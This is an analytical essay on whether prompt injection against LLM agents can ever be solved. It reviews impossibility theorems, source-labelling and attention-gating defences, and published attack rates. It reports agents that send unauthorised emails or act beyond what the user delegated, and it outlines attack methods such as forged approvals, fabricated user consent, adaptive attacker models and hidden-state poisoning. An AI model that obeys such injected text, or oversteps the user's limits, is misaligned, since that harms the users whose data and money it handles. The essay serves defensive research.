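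Real prompts also have gaps between them, because no text lies halfway between one token and the next. Bhatt and colleagues fill the gaps with a continuous surface fitted to observed prompts, but the point where the filter must fail may lie in a gap and correspond to no text. They therefore prove a separate result for finite sets of prompts, in which a filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every other prompt safe must turn two different prompts into the same one. Blocking an attack does this, because the attack and its harmless replacement both reach the model as the replacement, so any record of the attack has to be made before the filter acts.

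A stronger theorem gives conditions under which a whole region of prompts stays unsafe:

$$G>\ell\,(K+1)$$

G is how steeply the harm score rises at the boundary, K limits how much the filter can stretch the distance between two prompts, and ℓ is how fast the score changes in the direction the filter moves them. On the interval, G and ℓ are both 1, so the condition cannot hold. It requires a filter that moves prompts mostly in directions where the score hardly changes.

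To test this result, Bhatt and colleagues mapped GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a grid with 82 filled cells. They applied a filter that moved prompts at 89.5 degrees to the direction in which harm falls fastest. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and all three did, along with 65 others. This confirms the prediction for a filter that does little to make prompts safer. On the same map, a discontinuous filter that could move prompts by up to eight cells left none unsafe. On an earlier map of GPT-5-Mini, no prompt scored above the threshold, so the theorems did not apply.

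Bhatt and colleagues are clear about the scope of their results, which exclude:

- training the model and changing its architecture
- filters that block or redirect prompts, and other discontinuous filters
- checks on the model's output
- combinations of several defences, and thresholds that adapt
- review by people

### Behaviour that training makes rare

Training escapes the trilemma, but an earlier theorem concerns training directly. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

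$$P=\alpha\,P_-+(1-\alpha)\,P_+$$

Safety training makes α small. As in the Bayesian account of many-shot jailbreaking, text that is typical of the bad part raises its weight. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt brings the model's behaviour within ε of the bad part's, and that the number of sentences needed is at most

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

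where β measures how much more likely each sentence is under the bad part than under the good one. Suppose α is one in a billion and β is 5. Each sentence then multiplies the odds of the bad part by about 148. After four sentences its weight is 33 per cent, and after five it is 99 per cent. Both values lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer costs the attacker less than two more sentences at this value of β.

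A protective system prompt helps more, because the bound on the attack's length grows in proportion to the length of that prompt. Generating n answers and choosing the best adds only log n to the expression in brackets.

The critical assumption is that the bad part stays bad after every possible prompt. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any sentence, but this does not mean it contains such a part. For example, a model might write one insult in a billion sentences and then continue politely. The theorem does not apply to that model because no part of it stays insulting. If training had removed the bad part, α would be zero and the formula would give no finite length.

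Nobody knows how to extract these parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues instead fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and fed its sentences to the original chat model. The original began to behave badly after about three sentences, and a standard protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The experiment shows that the predicted kind of attack worked on a model from 2023, but it cannot show that every future model will contain the kind of bad part the theorem requires.

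The theorem also counts each hostile sentence in the prompt as evidence of how the model itself behaves, no matter who wrote it. If a model had learned not to treat the contents of an email as evidence of its own behaviour, hostile sentences there would be about equally likely under both parts. β would then be close to zero for an attacker who can write only emails, and the bound would no longer guarantee a short attack. Wolf and colleagues do not rule out two other defences: limiting prompt length and adjusting the model's internal vectors while it runs.

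### Filters that have to judge meaning

A filter can fail for a different reason if it has to work out what a text would do. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider prompts and answers that contain programs. Rice's theorem implies that no filter can decide for every program whether its behaviour is acceptable, whatever the standard, unless the standard accepts all behaviour or none. They concede that the theorem does not technically apply to real systems, because it assumes unlimited inputs and memory, but they point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice.

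Their second theorem does cover outputs of limited length. Suppose a model can give four answers, of which A, B and C are harmless and F is forbidden. The user can tell the model to swap F with any other answer, and knows how to reverse the swap. A filter that receives only "A" cannot determine whether the user will decode it as F. The same goes for B and C, so the filter has to block every answer to be sure of stopping F. This assumes that the model can carry out any such transformation and that the filter does not have access to the user's request. Glukhov and colleagues say the strict result no longer holds for a filter that checks both the request and the answer.

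Glukhov and colleagues assume that the attacker is a user who wants a forbidden answer, so their result is about jailbreaks. It also applies when an email assistant sends the forbidden answer to a stranger. A filter that searched outgoing mail for sales figures might miss them if they were encoded, but a rule against unknown recipients could be enforced without reading the message. Glukhov and colleagues also favour access control, which limits what untrusted inputs can reach.

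*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on filters from cryptography, mainly using time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can lock quickly but nobody can open without a long calculation. An attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle. A model with enough computing time can open it and comply, but a filter with much less computing time cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. A similar construction produces harmful outputs that even a filter with more computing time than the model cannot detect.

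These theorems prove only that some models defeat every efficient filter. The models in the proofs are built to solve the puzzles and obey the instructions inside. Ball and colleagues accept that this is contrived, but they note that a flaw in Ethereum contracts also looked purely theoretical until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. They conclude that safety needs judgement inside the model, not just filters outside it. Pant and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that safety needs something outside the model's shared processing. The two results are compatible, since one shows that filters around an untrusted model can't guarantee safety and the other shows that training alone can't. Neither rules out combining a trained model with a separate program that controls its tools.

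Such a program also has limits if the agent writes code. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads each program and approves it only on finite evidence that a machine can check. If the rule is never to perform a certain action, running a program will eventually reveal any violation, but no finite set of rules can certify every safe program. One program in the paper searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unproven, is true.

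A gatekeeper can refuse to run that program. The theorem applies to a gatekeeper that must approve every safe program, and few employers would insist on that. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can sometimes work from a checkable list that includes everything it must allow, excludes everything it must refuse, and may include or omit doubtful cases. A time limit makes every rule checkable, although checking some programs takes about as long as the limit. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from programs designed to cause it, not from typical ones. An assistant that only calls a fixed email tool avoids the problem because a program can check the recipient's address in one step.

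### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The broadest claim comes from Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reported in 2026 that the journal IEEE Security & Privacy had published his proof that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt makes the AI disregard them.

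In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that every policy will fail to stop some hostile prompts. Vassilev assumes that guardrails are finite sets of rules, that the number of possible prompts is unlimited, and that a guardrail works like a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The theorem then implies that some true statement has no proof the checker will accept.

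The proof follows a version of Gödel's theorem by Gregory Chaitin. The true statement is "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt. Suppose the checker could confirm this for some x with n equal to one million. A program could then search through all proofs until it found one that proves the statement for some prompt, and output that prompt. The program needs only some fixed instructions and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits, so it would be far shorter than a million bits. This contradicts the proof it found, which says that every program that outputs the prompt is longer than a million bits. So the checker can never confirm the statement for n equal to one million, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

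However, that statement is about the length of computer programs, not harm. Suppose a prompt asks for bomb-making instructions and then adds a million random letters. A filter may never be able to prove that no short program outputs this text, but it can block the prompt after reading the first line. The paper's own definitions even put x in the set of prompts that the policy treats as unacceptable and blocks.

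A system whose guardrail accepts only ten approved questions and blocks everything else is a counterexample to the general conclusion. No hostile prompt gets through, even though the checker is as incomplete as any other. Such a system is not very useful, but usefulness is not one of the theorem's conditions.

Vassilev also offers a version of the theorem for real models, whose contexts are finite. The theorem is supposed to produce a true statement that the checker fails to confirm. In one of the proof's two cases, however, the statement is false, and Vassilev still counts the checker's failure to confirm it as a success for the theorem. With finitely many prompts, a complete list of the harmful ones also exists in principle, though nobody could write it down.

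The conclusion may nevertheless be right about guardrails people would want to use. Vassilev's informal argument is more convincing than the proof. Attackers can disguise a request in endless ways, through metaphor, role-play or gradual escalation, and rules based on known patterns will miss some of them. This claim is about how hard it is to recognise intent, and attack rates are better evidence for it than Gödel's theorem. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find prompts that get past the guardrails, and wants defenders to keep searching for them until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

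### Assumptions and remaining options

| Theorem | What it assumes | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Pant and colleagues: no guarantee of perfect control within shared processing | Vectors from trusted and untrusted text overlap, and only finite training enforces the rule | A model that resists attacks without a certificate, built-in separation, tools under outside control |
| Bhatt and colleagues: no perfect continuous filter | Prompts form a space without gaps, and safe prompts pass unchanged | Filters that block, training, new architectures, output checks, human review |
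| Wolf and colleagues: some prompt brings out suppressed behaviour | Part of the model behaves badly after every prompt | Training that removes that part, limits on prompt length, control of internal vectors |
| Glukhov and colleagues: no filter can judge every program | Unlimited inputs and memory | Access control, strict lists of approved inputs and outputs |
| Glukhov and colleagues: no useful filter on outputs alone | The model can apply any encoding, and the filter does not see the request | Filters that see the request, access control |
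| Ball and colleagues: some models defeat all efficient filters | Time-lock puzzles exist, and the model is built to open them | Judgement trained into the model, filters for models not built this way |
| Pérez-Acle: no rulebook certifies every safe program | Arbitrary programs with no time limit | Refusing doubtful programs, time limits, a fixed set of simple tools |
| Vassilev: every checker misses some truth | The checker accepts only statements with a proof it can verify | Any guardrail that can block a prompt without proving that statement |

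## Whether the weakness belongs to transformers or to the task

The proof in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* covers only models without an enforced separation between instructions and data. A designer could try to avoid this result by replacing the transformer with another kind of network, or by building the separation into a transformer. But some of the weakness may come from the task itself. An email assistant, for example, has to act on what strangers write, whatever network it runs on.

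### Other ways of reading and writing text

A state-space model reads one token at a time and keeps what it remembers in a fixed number of values, the hidden state. It has no attention, so it cannot look back at an earlier token. In Mamba, a widely used design, each token changes the hidden state h by

$$h_t=A_t\,h_{t-1}+B_t\,x_t$$

where x_t is the token's vector, A_t controls how much of the old state survives, and B_t controls how much of the new token goes in. Both depend on the token itself, so hostile text can make the model forget faster. If each of six tokens keeps half of the old state, less than 2 per cent of it remains.

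Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) tested this in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*. They gave models a research abstract, a short hostile phrase and six more abstracts, then asked true-or-false questions about the first abstract. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (all correct), Mamba scored 0.24 without a hostile phrase and 0.09 on average with one. One phrase about deletion lowered its accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, and a version with harmless content still lowered it by 5.4, so the model was not simply following an instruction to forget.

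The comparison with transformers is imperfect. Pythia, a transformer of the same size trained on the same text, started at only 0.03, so its score could barely fall. SmolLM3, another small transformer, stayed above 0.98 throughout, but unlike Mamba it had been through instruction training. Still, the weakness follows from the equation, and transformers do not share it because attention can return to the original text. A few attention layers may compensate for it. Jamba, a hybrid in which seven-eighths of the blocks are Mamba blocks, scored at least 0.99 with each of these phrases.

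Jamba did worse against ordinary prompt injection. The table gives the attacks' success on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over three tasks.

| Model | Injected command alone | With an imitation of a finished task | With several tricks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba 1.7 Mini (hybrid) | 0.490 | 0.713 | 0.743 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (transformer) | 0.403 | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (transformer) | 0.272 | 0.398 | 0.165 |

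Le Mercier and colleagues attribute the rise from 0.490 to 0.743 to overwritten memory. The middle column makes this doubtful, because imitating a finished task multiplied the attack's success by about 1.46 on both Jamba and the larger Llama, which has no hidden state to overwrite. The three models also differ in size and training. The figures do show that replacing most of the attention layers did not protect Jamba. A model that forgets under attack also has an additional weakness, because an attacker's text might erase the developer's restrictions without contradicting them.

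Attack rates also vary considerably among transformers. Most chat models use a single stack of layers that reads and writes from left to right. An encoder-decoder transformer, an older design, uses one stack to read the whole input in both directions and another to write the answer. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the most relevant of several documents, then put a command into a document the model had passed over. Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model tested at two sizes, resisted these commands much better than the single-stack models did.

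The encoder may partly explain Flan-T5's resistance to injection, but the model was also smaller than most of the others, with at most 3 billion parameters. Yin and colleagues found that larger and more capable models were generally easier to hijack, and a model that follows few instructions will also follow few injected ones.

Diffusion language models start with a masked or random answer and refine all of it over many steps, usually with a transformer making the prediction at each step. In *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried jailbreaks on diffusion models. One well-known attack succeeded 16 per cent of the time on LLaDA-1.5, compared with about 50 per cent reported for Llama 3 8B. Drafts that began by complying often turned into refusals as the model revised them.

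He and colleagues explain this by assuming that every step multiplies the probability of an unsafe answer by some factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, thirty steps would reduce that probability to 4 per cent of its starting value. But the assumption failed for an attack that presented the harmful request as part of an innocent task. The estimated probability stayed high at each step, and the attack succeeded 64 per cent of the time on LLaDA-1.5. A simpler version of the attack also worked on Google's Gemini Diffusion. The early advantage was over attacks designed for models that write from left to right.

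For prompt injection, the evidence comes from *Only What You've Signed up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026). In its main example, a user asks an agent to share a report with Alice for viewing only, and hostile text tells the agent to give an outsider editing rights. Such text can redirect an ordinary diffusion agent. The paper's system finds the sensitive parts of the draft tool call at every step, such as the recipient, and limits them to the values that a policy for the task allows, while staying as close as it can to the model's own probabilities. If the draft gives the outsider a probability of 0.7, Alice 0.2 and Bob 0.1, and the policy allows only Alice and Bob, Alice's probability becomes 0.67 and Bob's 0.33.

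With a correct policy, no attack succeeded, including attacks adapted to the defence. The security came from the policy, which was based on the user's request and never on the hostile text, and a program could hold an ordinary transformer's tool calls to the same policy. Cardei and colleagues argue that diffusion makes enforcement more flexible because the model can still revise an early part of the call after drafting a later one. That may make the agent more useful.

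### Marking the source of every token

The other approach keeps the transformer but labels each token with its source. Role tags mark only the edges of a message, and their influence may fade over a long document. The program that assembles the context can track where every token came from and pass the labels to the network separately from the text, so nothing a stranger writes in an email can change the email's label.

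In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) marked the source of each token by adding an extra vector to the token's own. They trained four of these vectors, one each for system text, user text, data and the model's own output. Average resistance to attacks rose by up to 15.75 per cent on one set of tests and up to 18.68 per cent on another, while general instruction-following stayed the same or improved slightly.

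*ASIDE* replaces the addition with a rotation. It splits each data token's vector into pairs of entries and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). Instruction tokens keep their usual vectors. The rotation is fixed and adds no trainable parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to learn what it means. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, with no attacks among them. The models with the rotation scored between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points higher than ordinary models with the same training on the separation score the team had introduced earlier, and their usefulness hardly changed.

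They also tested prompt injections and retrained Wu's design for comparison. These are average attack success rates over the six models.

| Test | Ordinary model | Added vectors | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands hidden in emails, web pages and tables | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| Commands hidden in questions about code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| Commands at the end of the data | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
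| Commands at the start and end of the data | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

The averages combine very different results. In the third test, the rotation reduced attacks on Mistral 7B from 33.4 to 9.6 per cent, but on Llama 2 7B only from 44.3 to 43.7 per cent. The added vectors did much less than Wu and colleagues had reported, perhaps because some of their training data contained attacks and the training data used here did not.

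Measurements inside Llama 3.1 8B suggest why rotation works better. At the first layer, a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens under both designs. In later layers, this separation largely persisted with rotation but was lost with added vectors. Zverev and colleagues then gave injected commands the unrotated vectors and changed nothing else, and the model carried out nearly twice as many of them. The rotation was therefore one cause of the model's resistance to injection.

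All of these attacks were fixed in advance, and each conversation had a single turn. The design worked poorly on agent tasks. When Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted it to GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, in *Heads of Security*, the model largely lost the ability to call tools. The best of the several versions they tried completed 10 per cent of the tasks in one standard agent benchmark and almost none in three others.

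### Attention that depends on the source

Shilov and colleagues leave the token vectors alone and change attention. Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, which work in parallel and specialise in different jobs. Some help the model follow instructions and others copy or compare text. Shilov and colleagues give every head a small table of gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the source of the token doing the looking and the source of the token it looks at. In a simplified form, the attention that a token pays to token j is

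$$\tilde a_j=\frac{\gamma_j\,e^{s_j}}{\sum_i \gamma_i\,e^{s_i}}$$

where s_j is the usual score and γ_j is the gate for token j's source. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the customer's request and a stranger's command. With a gate of 1 for the request and 0.1 for the command, the shares become 91 and 9 per cent. Another head can keep its gates open, so the model can still summarise the email. If all the text has the same source, the gates cancel out and the model works exactly as before.

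In Llama 3.3 70B this adds 46,080 numbers, which are all that training changes. Each training example pairs a user's request with an injected command, and training rewards the answer that obeys the user. Shilov and colleagues compared the gates with SecAlign, which fine-tunes many more weights on the same kind of data.

They then used adaptive attacks. For the first, they used reinforcement learning to train another language model to rewrite injected commands until a particular target model obeyed. The table gives the best attacker's success rate on new goals, and the target's score on a hard multiple-choice exam given with five solved questions in the prompt.

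| Defence | Attacks, GPT-OSS-20B | Attacks, Llama 3.3 70B | Exam, GPT-OSS-20B | Exam, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 68.3% | 56.3% |
| SecAlign | 85% | 82% | 59.4% | 16.1% |
| Gates | 10% | 1% | 67.2% | 54.8% |

The gates performed far better than anything else in the comparison, but 10 per cent probably underestimates how often an attacker could succeed. That figure came from an attacker trained against SecAlign. The attacker trained directly against the gated GPT-OSS model succeeded in only 3.2 per cent of its training attempts, so it got little feedback to learn from. An attacker trained with a better method might find weaknesses that these two missed.

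The second attack assumed an attacker who had the model's weights and could use them to calculate which tokens to append to a command. The gates roughly tripled the computation needed to reach a 50 per cent success rate, but did not stop the attacker from reaching it. An outsider who emails a commercial assistant does not have its weights, but the result means that a determined attacker can still hijack the gated model.

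Gating's effect on usefulness depends on the task. On one standard set of agent tasks, the gated Llama completed slightly more than the original (58.5 against 53.7 per cent), and injections succeeded 0.9 per cent of the time instead of 23.1. On AgentDyn, a set with changing environments, gating lowered its completion rate from 33.7 to 18.3 per cent. Gating also made GPT-OSS worse at reporting attacks. When asked to summarise emails and flag injected commands, the gated model flagged 3.1 per cent of the commands, compared with 11.0 per cent before. A minority of the gates increase attention to untrusted text, and with only those switched on, the model flagged 28.2 per cent. It may be hard to find a single setting that lets a model pay enough attention to hostile text to report it without also making the model unsafe.

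These experiments weaken the claim that prompt injection is architectural in the sense of premise 5 of the retraining argument. A gated transformer is still a transformer and still receives its input in one sequence, yet it resists attacks that almost always succeed against the same network without gates. In terms of implicit weight updates, a closed gate shrinks the update that hostile text can cause. But the gates rely on the program's labels to determine which text is trusted, and the labels help only if the agent never has to act on the labelled text. Shilov and colleagues mention installing a software package as a task where the agent has to follow outside instructions.

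### The department head's approval

Suppose an assistant receives an email that requests a travel refund and includes the sentence "this request has been approved by the department head". Perfect labels would identify the email as the source of that sentence, but not whether the department head had approved anything. If the approval is real, the refund should go ahead, but a defence that ignores everything in emails would block it.

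Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, use this case to argue that separating instructions from data is the wrong goal for capable agents. They borrow the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, which holds that whether it is right to pass on information depends on the norms of the setting. A patient's test results may go from a laboratory to the patient's doctor, but should not go to the patient's employer. The theory describes each flow of information with five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply to an agent's actions.

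| Parameter | Question for the agent | In the refund email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who is making the request? | The employee, or somebody posing as the employee |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The owner of the bank account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are affected? | The employer, whose money it is |
| Information type | What is the agent being asked to do? | Make a payment |
| Transmission principle | On what authority? | The department head's approval |

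On this account, a prompt injection supplies a false value for one of the parameters, chosen so that the action would be appropriate if the value were true. An older injection that tells the model to disregard its instructions claims an authority the writer lacks. A forged approval does the same, but it is harder to recognise because genuine emails contain the same statement.

The argument for impossibility follows from this. A fixed rule that rejects every approval claimed in an email will reject genuine ones, and a rule that accepts them all will accept forgeries. Checking the parameters is not always enough. For example, an email may ask the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday. Confirming serves the user if that is true, but the same request is an attack if the claim is false.

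An appendix turns part of this into a theorem. Take two situations that look exactly the same to the agent, one with a genuine request and one with a forgery. The agent has to act with the same probability p in both, so

$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{acts on the forgery}}+\underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{refuses the genuine request}}=1$$

The one-line proof is clearly correct, but it does not imply that an agent will mishandle half of its emails. If one approval in a hundred is forged, an agent will be wrong in 1 per cent of cases if it accepts them all and in 99 per cent if it rejects them all. Which policy is better depends on how much harm a forgery does.

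The theorem applies only if the two situations look identical to the assistant, and often it can find a difference. It could look for the approval in the company's records, check a cryptographic signature or ask the department head, then pay one refund and refuse the other. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, but reply that attackers can invent an unlimited variety of contexts, while each method of verification covers only some of them.

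That reply is weaker for actions than for claims. An email can make any number of claims, but an assistant has only a few ways to do serious harm, such as paying money, sending files outside the company and deleting records. A developer can require independent confirmation for each of those, whatever the email says. The waiting client is a better example for their side, because there may be no record to check the claim against. Confirmation also takes someone's time, and an assistant that asked about every meeting would save its user very little of it.

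### What the experiments measured

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used a language model to write 4,200 pairs of business emails. The two emails in a pair differ in one clause. One claims that the assistant already has permission to reply, and the other says only that a reply from the assistant would be welcome. They ran all 8,400 emails through two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's prompt injection detector. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on AUROC, the ranking measure that Gupta and Tembey also used, on which guessing would score 0.5.

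This is a gap in what such detectors cover, but no detector could have closed it from the email alone, because whether the claim is false depends on what the user told the assistant. Prompt Guard did not have that information.

In the next experiment the assistant did have it. The user asked only for a summary, so it should not have sent anything.

| Model | Replied to neutral emails | Replied to emails claiming permission |
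|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| SecAlign, based on the same Llama | 85.1% | 88.2% |

The attacker's false claim of authority explains little of SecAlign's 88.2 per cent rate of unauthorised replies. The claim added only 3 or 4 percentage points to either model's rate compared with neutral emails, so the result is weak evidence that training against prompt injection backfires when an attacker claims authority. Both models often ignored the limits of the user's request, and SecAlign did so more often. Its training may have made it less responsive to familiar attack wording without teaching it what the user has authorised it to do.

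The assistant's standing instructions may have contributed. They required it to send email directly whenever appropriate, without asking the user first, which ruled out the most obvious form of verification.

The largest figure comes from an adaptive attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same instructions. A second copy of the model wrote emails, received a judge's comments on each failure and tried again, up to 45 times for each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7 per cent of them, compared with 0.67 per cent for the original emails. In 61.4 per cent of cases the first email was enough. The best emails, unchanged, also succeeded 92.6 per cent of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3 per cent against GPT-5.2 and 63.3 per cent against GPT-5.4.

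These results are alarming for anyone running such an assistant, but they do not measure how much of the problem is unavoidable. The most successful emails contained fabricated evidence that the user had already agreed, and the model took it for the user's own words, although the program had a record that all of it came from outside. A model that kept track of the source would at least have identified the evidence as a stranger's account of what the user said, and could have checked it against the user's actual messages. Much of the 96.7 per cent may therefore come from the confusion about sources that the gates are meant to reduce, but nobody has yet run this attack on a gated model.

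Attacks that used only persuasion would be a purer test of the argument. They rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time on GPT-5.2, but the attacking model repeatedly broke the rule against inventing the user's consent, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that figure only as an illustration.

Two further experiments had no attacker. In the first, a user delegated one kind of work to the agent, and a colleague then asked the agent to do something outside that work. Three models carried out between 29.9 and 36.2 per cent of these requests. After the agent had handled some ordinary requests from the same colleague, the rates fell to 7.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 24 per cent for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the second experiment, a colleague's email combined an authorised task with a request to send an unapproved message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent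 the message in 65 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2 still sent it in 12 per cent of cases, and the other two never did. These failures are not a fixed property of the task or of the transformer, because failure rates differed by a factor of ten between models of the same general design, and one sentence from the user removed most of the errors.

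### How people deal with the same problem

A clerk who receives the refund email also cannot tell from the text whether the approval is real. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, January 2026), Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan ask why a drive-through worker would not hand over the cash drawer to a customer who asked for it as part of an order.

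Schneier and Raghavan describe three layers of protection. Instinct gives people a rough sense of what is normal and makes them careful about actions they cannot undo. Social experience tells them who has been honest before. Institutions add training, approvals and a manager to call. People also stop and reconsider when something feels wrong, a habit the two call an interruption reflex. Language models lack this reflex and tend to answer when a worker would ask the manager.

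None of this makes people immune. For years, a man called fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. In terms of contextual integrity, he supplied a false sender and a false authority, and the deception worked without a transformer being involved. Long frauds work similarly, building up a false context until the final request seems reasonable.

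The comparison supports Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's claim that some deception works on any agent that relies on what other people tell it. It does not support the idea that agents and people are equally easy to fool, and neither work tested the same emails on both. An attacker also has advantages against software that a swindler lacks against a person. The attacking model in the experiment could try 45 emails on an assistant that remembered none of the earlier ones, while a clerk would probably have become suspicious long before the last. The successful emails then worked on other companies' models.

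Schneier and Raghavan call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem" and add that giving agents tools makes it worse, but a paragraph later they write that scientists do not know how much of it is inherent and how much comes from training. They attribute models' overconfidence and tendency to please to training, and their lack of an interruption reflex to engineering. For a drive-through, they recommend a model trained narrowly on food orders that passes anything else to a manager. Their essay on Schneier on Security describes this as a trade-off in which an agent can have only two of speed, intelligence and security, but it does not prove that an agent cannot have all three.

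### Which failures would survive a better design

When the assistant obeys the stranger's command to forward the sales figures, that is a failure a better architecture could prevent. The customer wanted a summary, the program had a record of who wrote the email, and the assistant had no reason to follow instructions in it. Source labels and gates already stop most such attacks in tests, and nothing in the task requires the rest to succeed. The same applies to an email that passes off a stranger's words as the user's.

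An assistant that replies to an email when the user asked for a summary needs better training or clearer limits. Labeling the email as external would not help much, because the assistant may already identify its source correctly and still treat a reply as useful.

Some tasks require an agent to follow instructions from untrusted sources, so it can't cleanly separate instructions from data. A coding agent that installs a package has to follow the steps in the package's documentation, and labeling that documentation "untrusted" doesn't help the agent tell an honest guide from a hostile one. The agent can compare the steps with what the user wanted, run them where they can do little damage, or look for a second source. Human programmers can take the same precautions, but they still sometimes install malicious software.

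The refund email belongs with these cases only when the approval cannot be checked. If the company keeps a record of approvals, the assistant can check it and disregard the email's claim of approval. If the department head approves refunds verbally and nobody records them, then a transformer, a state-space model or a clerk will have to either pay some false claims or refuse some true ones.

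## Whether the vulnerability is permanent in practice

Source labels and gates have so far protected only research models, but companies already sell agents that browse the web and read email. There is now more than a year of published attack rates for these products, along with official statements about how much of the problem can be fixed. We can use this record to test each meaning of "permanent": that nobody will ever guarantee zero failures, that failure rates will not fall, and that nobody can prevent the harm.

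### Official statements about a guarantee

In November 2025, Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" while announcing its most resistant model yet. On 8 December, David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described the problem as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor at Pillar Security, told a security conference in June 2026 that prompt injection remained an unsolved architectural problem.

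David C and Fogel both point out that models lack an enforced internal boundary between trusted instructions and other text. That describes present models well, but Shilov's gates already provide part of such a boundary. Fogel also seems to expect a change, since the advice applies only until models and the software that runs them can enforce one.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which persist because scammers keep adapting. That reason would apply to any agent that acts on what strangers write, including a human, so it does not depend on transformers.

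None of these statements is proven, and the impossibility theorems don't prove them for a whole system (the defence trilemma, for example, doesn't cover filters that block). Anthropic doesn't predict that the vulnerability will be permanent. It aims for agents that can do valuable work "without significant prompt injection risk", a lower standard than zero failures. For now, David C advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk that no product removes, and to avoid using language models in systems that can't tolerate that risk.

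### Attack rates in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's browser agent has one of the longer public records of prompt injection testing. In August 2025 Anthropic ran 123 prompt injection test cases against the first version. The attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without added protection and 11.2 per cent with it. Willison called the lower figure "a catastrophic failure rate".

In November Anthropic ran the same test on older and newer models. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. It adapted its attacks, combining techniques already known to work. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

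| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the new safeguards, which include classifiers that scan all untrusted text before the model uses it. They cut Sonnet 4's rate from 10.7 to 2.0 per cent without any change to the model. Better training made a smaller difference, as the lower rates for Opus 4.5 show.

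By August 2026, no prompt injection attack had succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in the 129 scenarios of Anthropic's browser tests, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

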